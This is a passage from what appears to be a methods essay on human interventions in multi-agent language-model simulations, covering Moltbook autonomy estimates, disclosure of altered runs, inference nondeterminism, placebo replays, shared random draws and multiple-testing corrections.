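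In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work this out from timing. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly and that a person's prompts would disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3.

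Li classified agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify. None of the six most talked-about phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

No one had a list of which posts people had prompted, so Li tested the method on a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But the same study also reports a high share of regular agents in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. The two explanations conflict,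 which weakens the shutdown as a test.

Irregular timing also has other causes. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists several, including replies to mentions, repeated attempts after an error and a laptop shutting down. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 of the most active agents and found irregular timing in 99. Yet these agents typically acted in rapid bursts, and one had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, too fast for a person. The comparison with Li's study isn't exact, because it includes comments as well as posts. Automatic posting doesn't rule out human direction, since a person may have written the script.

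Owners can also influence what an agent posts without prompting those posts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter/X accounts. The agents resembled their own owners more closely than they resembled randomly selected users, and the resemblance held for agents without a public description. The study suggests that agents come to resemble their owners through everyday use, which would not affect the timing of their posts.

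Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that no method can determine whether an agent wrote a single post on its own, because its owner could have privately instructed it to write the same thing at the same time. They allow a partial exception when an agent responds to outside news faster than a person could type an instruction, since it then probably acted alone. They also note that a platform could partly solve the problem by publishing the agents' instructions.

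This uncertainty affects research on other questions. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and found that activity on Moltbook follows many of the same statistical patterns as human online communities. If people prompted a large share of those posts, they may account for some of the resemblance. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it, because it had not confirmed that every account was non-human.

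*When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners on Moltbook write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so autonomy there is a matter of degree. Labeling every post "human" or "agent" would therefore be too coarse, and the change log needs a field for the method of each change as well as its author. A simulation has the advantage that the operator can fill in both fields at the time of the change, with almost no effort.

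### What to disclose with an altered run

The most relevant reporting guideline is ODD+LLM, which Downes and colleagues published in November 2026. It extends ODD, the usual template for describing agent-based simulations, with sections on the agents' architecture, their identities, the model's settings, each call to the model, and validation.

One detail of the instructions can greatly change a simulation's results. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published game in which 24 agents try to agree on a letter. With the original instructions, which have the model answer as an outside observer, 7 of 20 runs settled on the letter that the agents individually favoured. When the instructions addressed the model as a player, all 20 did. The rebuilt game used a different model from the original, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

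None of the items in the five new sections covers a person's changes during a run. Researchers could follow the standard in full, describe the six firms precisely, and never mention that an operator wrote B's reply. Until the standard includes such an item, they should add the following:

- a note beside every result that comes from an altered branch
- the number of interventions of each kind, including automatic nudges and default replies
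- the purpose of each change, and whether the operator chose it before seeing any results
- every branch, preview and repeated attempt, including those the researchers abandoned
- the change log, its last hash, and the name of whoever outside the project holds a copy of that hash

Luo and Guan set a good example by reporting that they discarded one attempt that ran over a time limit. They also publish stored runs separately from the files needed to start a new one. Readers of an altered run need both, because the starting files alone would produce a market without the override.

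For the six firms, a short statement in the main text could read:

> In round 4, an operator reversed two of firm B's decisions, so that B accepted A and refused C, to test whether A survives with B as its partner. The operator planned this before round 1. A first attempt left an error in C's memory and ended in round 7; the archive includes it as branch 2. Nobody made any other change to the agents or the market.

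The last sentence is the hardest to support. Under the rules that Zhao and colleagues propose for such claims, a single unlogged change would contradict it. To support it, the researchers need a record that the operator did not control and that would have captured any other change. If they kept no such record, or lost it, the claim is undecidable, and they should write instead that the log contains no other changes.

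## Replaying an altered run and measuring the effect

Suppose A goes bankrupt in round 8 of the original run but survives to round 10 in branch 3, where B accepted its offer. Although the override is the only change in the change log, A might also have survived if the operator had rerun the market from round 4 without it. To tell whether the override helped A survive, the operator needs many replays with the override and many without it.

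### Why two replays from one checkpoint differ

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the program draws one at random. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

Replaying a run often doesn't reproduce the same text, because computers round numbers, and a rounded sum can depend on the order in which its parts are added. These tiny errors can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts differed from that point on.

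Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of processors and in the batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a set of competition maths problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these set-ups. When the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, the variation on that test disappeared.

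Using the same hosted model every time doesn't avoid the problem, because the batch size changes with the number of other users. B's reply to A can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, identifies changing batch size as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. In the lab's demonstration, which *The Unseen Variable* summarises, 1,000 requests with the same prompt produced 80 different texts. With software that calculates in the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running openly available models.

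A fixed random seed doesn't make a model's replies repeatable if the server's arithmetic varies. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sent a hosted model the same request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies contained three different programs, and only 18 of the 50 were fully correct.

In a multi-agent run, the order of messages adds more variation. Suppose A has one free place in round 5 and offers it to both D and E, who accept. If the program processes replies as they arrive, the firm that replies faster gets the place, so the result can change between replays even if both firms make the same decisions. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that compete for a space or a limited object. The operator can prevent it by having the program collect all the replies in a round,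 then process them in a random order that it saves with the checkpoint.

Order also determines what each agent reads before it answers. In *Everyone Contributes!* (2025), three small models worked on the same questions in turn. On one general-knowledge test, they scored 48% in one order and 78% in another. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for three debaters. The first speaker influenced everyone's attitudes early on, but by the concluding remarks the attitudes were much the same whoever had started.

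### How far runs drift apart

The closest measurements to the six-firm market come from *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), which simulated a supply chain of four language-model firms. A retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier ordered goods from one another for 12 periods, and some games included a fire at the supplier. The main measure was the variance of each firm's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

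Amar then repeated games with the same customer demand, prompts and settings. In one game, the supplier's ratio was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second, although every model call succeeded both times. The fire appeared to have almost no effect on the variability of the factory's orders in the first set of games, but to make them about six times as variable in the second. Supply chains may be an extreme case because they magnify small differences in early orders, but a market in which firms compete for a few partners could behave similarly.

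Other simulations vary much less between runs. In *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026), a model drove 22 simulated vehicles and chose to keep a steady speed in 44.2%, 42.5% and 46.2% of its decisions with three different seeds. Each percentage covers 13,200 decisions, whereas A's survival is a single event that may depend on one deal.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by single agents at programming tasks. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the success rates more stable.

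The default replies that replace failed calls can also distort a comparison. In Amar's first set of games, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed, and the program recorded each failure as an order for nothing. If the operator runs all the altered replays on a busy afternoon and all the placebo replays at night, a difference in failed calls could look like an effect of the override. Alternating the two kinds of replay and reporting the failures in each is safer.

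### The effect of an override

The effect is the mean outcome over k replays with the override, minus the mean over k placebo replays:

effect = (Y₁ + … + Yₖ) / k − (Z₁ + … + Zₖ) / k

Y is the outcome of an altered replay, and Z is the outcome of a placebo replay. In this example, each is 1 if A survives to round 10 and 0 if it doesn't.

The original run can't replace the placebo replays because it is only one random result, and the operator may have picked it for an override because it went badly. After an unlucky run, the next one will usually go better whatever the operator does. Placebo replays also use the same code as the override replays to restore the market and insert a reply, so a fault such as an incomplete checkpoint affects both groups.

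The comparison includes every replay, even those in which B goes back on its rewritten acceptance. Dropping only those would leave a favourable selection of altered replays and make the comparison unfair.

Suppose A survives in 13 of 20 altered replays and 6 of 20 placebo replays. The rates are 65% and 30%, so the effect is 35 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.148

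or 14.8 points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 6 to 64 points. The override probably helps A, but the data fit anything from a slight benefit to a very large one. An exact test, which suits small samples better, is a little less favourable. It gives a 5.6% chance of a gap at least this wide if the override makes no difference.

With five replays of each kind, a result of 3 survivals against 1 does not show that the override has an effect, even though the gap is 40 points. If the override does nothing, chance alone decides how the four survivals fall among the ten replays. Of the 210 ways to place them, 110 give a split of three to one or a more uneven one, so a gap at least this wide would appear 52% of the time.

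Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs in advance. If the true survival rates are 65% and 30%, the operator needs about 28 replays in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If the rates are 60% and 40%, the operator needs about 95. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many replays.

### Why six firms are not six cases

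Twenty replays give a sample of 20, even though they contain 120 firms, because the firms in one replay share customers and trade with each other. Firm A's survival may depend on firm B's, or come at firm C's expense.

If r is the correlation between the fates of two firms in the same replay, n firms in groups of m carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent firms. With r at 0.5, the 120 firms are worth about 34. The simplest solution is to calculate one figure for each replay, such as the number of firms that survive, and compare those figures.

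All 40 replays also begin with the same first three rounds. They can show what the override does from this checkpoint, but they are only one case of a market in which B has to choose between A and C. A similar limit applies to *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which covers 468 runs of agents that influence each other's opinions. The runs used only three seeds, and those with the same seed shared their agents' initial opinions, so the researchers warn against treating them as independent replications. To study such markets in general, the operator should start many runs from round 1, make the same kind of override in each, and treat each starting run as one case. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses 30 runs of its simulated forum with different seeds for this reason.

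### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the same formula to score how well language models correct another model's mistakes. The agent under review works alone in a simulated back office, where it looks up orders, issues refunds and sends emails. After a failed run, a reviewing model reads the full record and chooses one action to replace. The program then does the following:

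1. It returns to the start and repeats every recorded action up to the chosen step, checking that each result matches the record exactly.
2. It carries out the replacement action and lets the original agent finish the task, five times.
3. It does the same five times with the agent's original action, as the placebo.

The tests used 62 failed runs, chosen because the agent had failed repeatedly and rarely recovered when restarted from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. It recovered in 3.5% of those restarts on average. When the program restarted the same runs from a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The chance of recovery evidently depends on where a replay begins, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the override.

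One failed run shows how much the choice of step matters. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent an email missing required details.

| Replacement | Successes with it | Successes in the placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a complete email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

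The third reviewer acted only one step earlier than the first but made matters worse by changing a refund. With five replays in each group, only the first of these results would be hard to explain by chance. The benchmark's precision comes from averaging over 62 runs.

Grok 4.7 had the best average score of the 13 reviewing models, at 51.3 points, with an interval from 40 to 63. The ranking is uncertain because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for multiple comparisons.

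They also tested models as live supervisors. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action in the run, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it reviewed finished failures and 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The paired difference was 14.5 points, with an interval from 5 to 23. The other three models that were tested both ways showed no clear difference.

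GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. A person who finds the right override after watching a full run may also have missed it live, but ReplayRCA doesn't test that. Its supervisors were models, each watching a single agent, and 41 of the 62 failures came from the same agent model.

### Repairs that may have been luck

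Two studies of agent teams show why the placebo matters. *DoVer* (2025), by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, automates the editing that people do by hand in AGDebugger. A model reads a failed run, guesses which step went wrong, and rewrites the instruction or plan at that point. The team is then rerun from a checkpoint three times for each edit.

These edits led to success in 17.6% of continuations on two sets of harder tasks, 27.5% on a set of easier ones and 49.0% on maths problems. Sometimes any of several edits could repair the same failure. On the first three sets, between 29% and 67% of the edits were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen.

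The main results don't include reruns from the same point with the original message left in place, so it is unclear how many repairs came from the edit and how many from rerunning the rest of the run. Two methods that criticised the final answer and tried again repaired none of 26 failures, but they started from the end of a run, so they can't show how often a team would have recovered from the middle without an edit.

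Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often rerunning a failed task repairs the failure. They collected 536 failures by three kinds of agent team on web tasks, and up to three fresh attempts repaired 6.90% of them. Their own system, SymTrace, feeds the team its stored model replies and tool results up to a suspicious step, adds an instruction based on what looks wrong there, and lets the team continue. A single intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures. A single restart from a random step, without evidence of what looked wrong, repaired 3.73%, so the ability to restart partway through doesn't explain the improvement.

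A successful run can also fail by chance when it is repeated. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and the team of agents failed in 85 of the 162 repeats, even though the model ran at temperature 0. An operator who replays a successful run with an override and sees it fail could easily blame the override.

A successful outcome may not mean that the original fault is gone either. In one task, the team had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over a ten-year period. Its first attempt failed because it couldn't extract the weather records. In a rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but it still hadn't obtained the records and admitted relying on general historical patterns. Similarly, A might survive an altered replay of the six-firm market because a rival failed, not because of B's deliveries.

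### Reusing the same random draws

The operator can reduce the influence of luck by giving an altered replay and a placebo replay the same luck. For customer demand, this means using the same random numbers in both. For a model's text, Gumbel-max sampling does something similar. For each possible token v with probability pᵥ, the program draws a random number gᵥ from a particular distribution, the standard Gumbel, and then picks the token with the highest value of

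log pᵥ + gᵥ

This selects each token with exactly its intended probability. The program can save the values of g and reuse them with a different prompt.

For example, suppose F is about to write "buy" or "wait", with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the draws are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are −0.31 for "buy" and −0.02 for "wait", so F waits. In the altered replay, F has heard about A's partnership with B, and the probability of "buy" rises to 62%. With the same draws, F still waits. If the news instead raised the probability to 75%, F would buy. With fresh draws, F's choices in the two replays would differ nearly half the time even if the news had no effect on F.

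Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, applied this to a single agent that configures a mobile-phone mast, to predict what would have happened if the user had worded a request differently. They reused the model's draws and estimated the random conditions on the network. Across 100 test cases, their average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the whole system again with the new request. Both parts of the method contribute to this improvement, so it doesn't measure how much reusing the model's draws helps on its own.

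The method becomes less useful once conversations diverge. If A's message is one word longer in the altered replay, the draw that once decided its 20th word may now decide a word with a different role in the sentence. If B and A exchange an extra message, draws meant for D may go to E. The operator can reduce this misalignment by giving each firm a separate sequence of draws in each round, so that a longer message in round 4 doesn't shift the draws in round 5. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* describes a simple version, in which the seed for round t is the run's seed plus 9,973 × t. But if A and B discuss prices in one replay and a late delivery in the other, even perfectly aligned draws preserve little, because the conversations have little in common. The operator also needs control over how the model picks its tokens, which usually requires an openly available model.

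Whether shared draws help depends on how closely the two outcomes move together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula for n pairs:

variance with shared draws = variance with separate draws − (2 / n) × covariance of the two outcomes

Sharma tested shared seeds in a simulated economy without language models, which had 100 households and a government that learned its tax policy. Introducing a basic income lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of wealth inequality, by 0.039. Accounting for the shared seeds, the 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma treated the same runs as independent, the interval was −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharing seeds does not help if the two runs' outcomes are unrelated, and it makes the estimate less precise if they tend to move in opposite directions.

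For the six firms, the 20 altered and 20 placebo replays would form 20 pairs. Suppose A survives in both replays in 5 pairs, only in the altered replay in 8, only in the placebo replay in 1, and in neither in 6. The effect is still 35 points, but the approximate interval narrows from 6–64 points to 10–60 points. Sharing only customer demand may narrow it much less. The results of Amar's repeated games differed up to 17-fold even though demand was identical.

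If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, 20 placebo replays with the same random draws will be identical, so their agreement is not evidence that the result is reliable. Each of the 20 pairs therefore needs its own set of random draws.

### Several overrides in one run

Suppose A fails in most runs because it has neither materials nor customers. The operator considers two new overrides, one that makes E supply A in round 5 and one that makes F buy from A in round 6. The table gives A's survival rate for each combination.

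| | F decides for itself | F buys from A |
|---|---|---|
| E decides for itself | 30% | 35% |
| E supplies A | 35% | 70% |

Tested alone, each override adds 5 points, raising the result from 30 to 35, and the operator might dismiss both. Together, they add 40, raising it to 70. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain, which is 40 − 5 − 5 = 30 points.

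Overrides can also duplicate each other's effects. If either of two overrides raised A's survival to 60% and both together did no better, each would look valuable when tested alone but useless when the operator applied both and then removed only that one.

The remedy is to replay all four combinations from the same checkpoint. This takes more replays than a single comparison, because the interaction combines the uncertainty of four rates. With 20 replays of each combination, the interval around the 30-point interaction would run from about −11 to 71. With 40 of each, it would be as narrow as the interval for B's acceptance of A.

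The second override also needs a rule for replays in which the situation has changed. After E supplies A in round 5, A may no longer make F an offer in round 6, so the operator would have nothing to accept. A workable rule is "if A offers F goods in round 6, F accepts". The operator should write this rule before the replays and report how often it applied.

Five overrides produce 32 combinations, which may be too many to run. The operator can test only the combinations that the research question concerns, or credit each override with its Shapley value, the kind of average behind the SHAP scores in SCSimulator. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that calculates these values. In the example, each override adds 5 points when it comes first and 35 when it comes second, so each gets a credit of 20. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that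 the method can reveal whether overrides duplicate or reinforce each other. But the average alone hides that each override does little without the other, so the operator should also report the separate results.

### Picking the best result

If eight overrides have no effect and the operator tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

assuming that the tests are independent. The best result will also look better than it is. If A's true survival rate is 30% under all eight overrides, and each gets 20 replays, A will survive about 9 times on average under the luckiest one. That looks like a gain of 15 points.

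Repeating a single override can mislead in the same way. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved an average of 34.4% of its tasks in a single attempt, but solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts. If A has a 30% chance of survival, it will survive at least one of five unchanged replays 83% of the time. An operator who shows only a replay in which A survives can therefore make almost any override look successful.

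One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Holm correction, which Canale and Soulis used, sorts the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the override has no effect. With eight tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 8, or about 0.006, the next below 0.05 / 7, and so on until one fails. The result of 13 survivals against 6 has a p-value of 0.056, far above the 0.006 limit. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size under that limit, the operator would need about 46 replays of each kind instead of 28.

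The other remedy is to choose the override with one set of replays and measure its effect with another. The operator could run 10 replays of each of the eight overrides, pick the most promising, and then run 40 new altered replays and 40 new placebo replays. The estimate uses only the new replays, so the luck that made the override look promising can't inflate it. This works only if the operator chooses the outcome to measure and the number of new replays beforehand. Adding replays until the gap looks convincing, or switching from A's survival to A's profit because the survival result was disappointing, brings back the selection problem.
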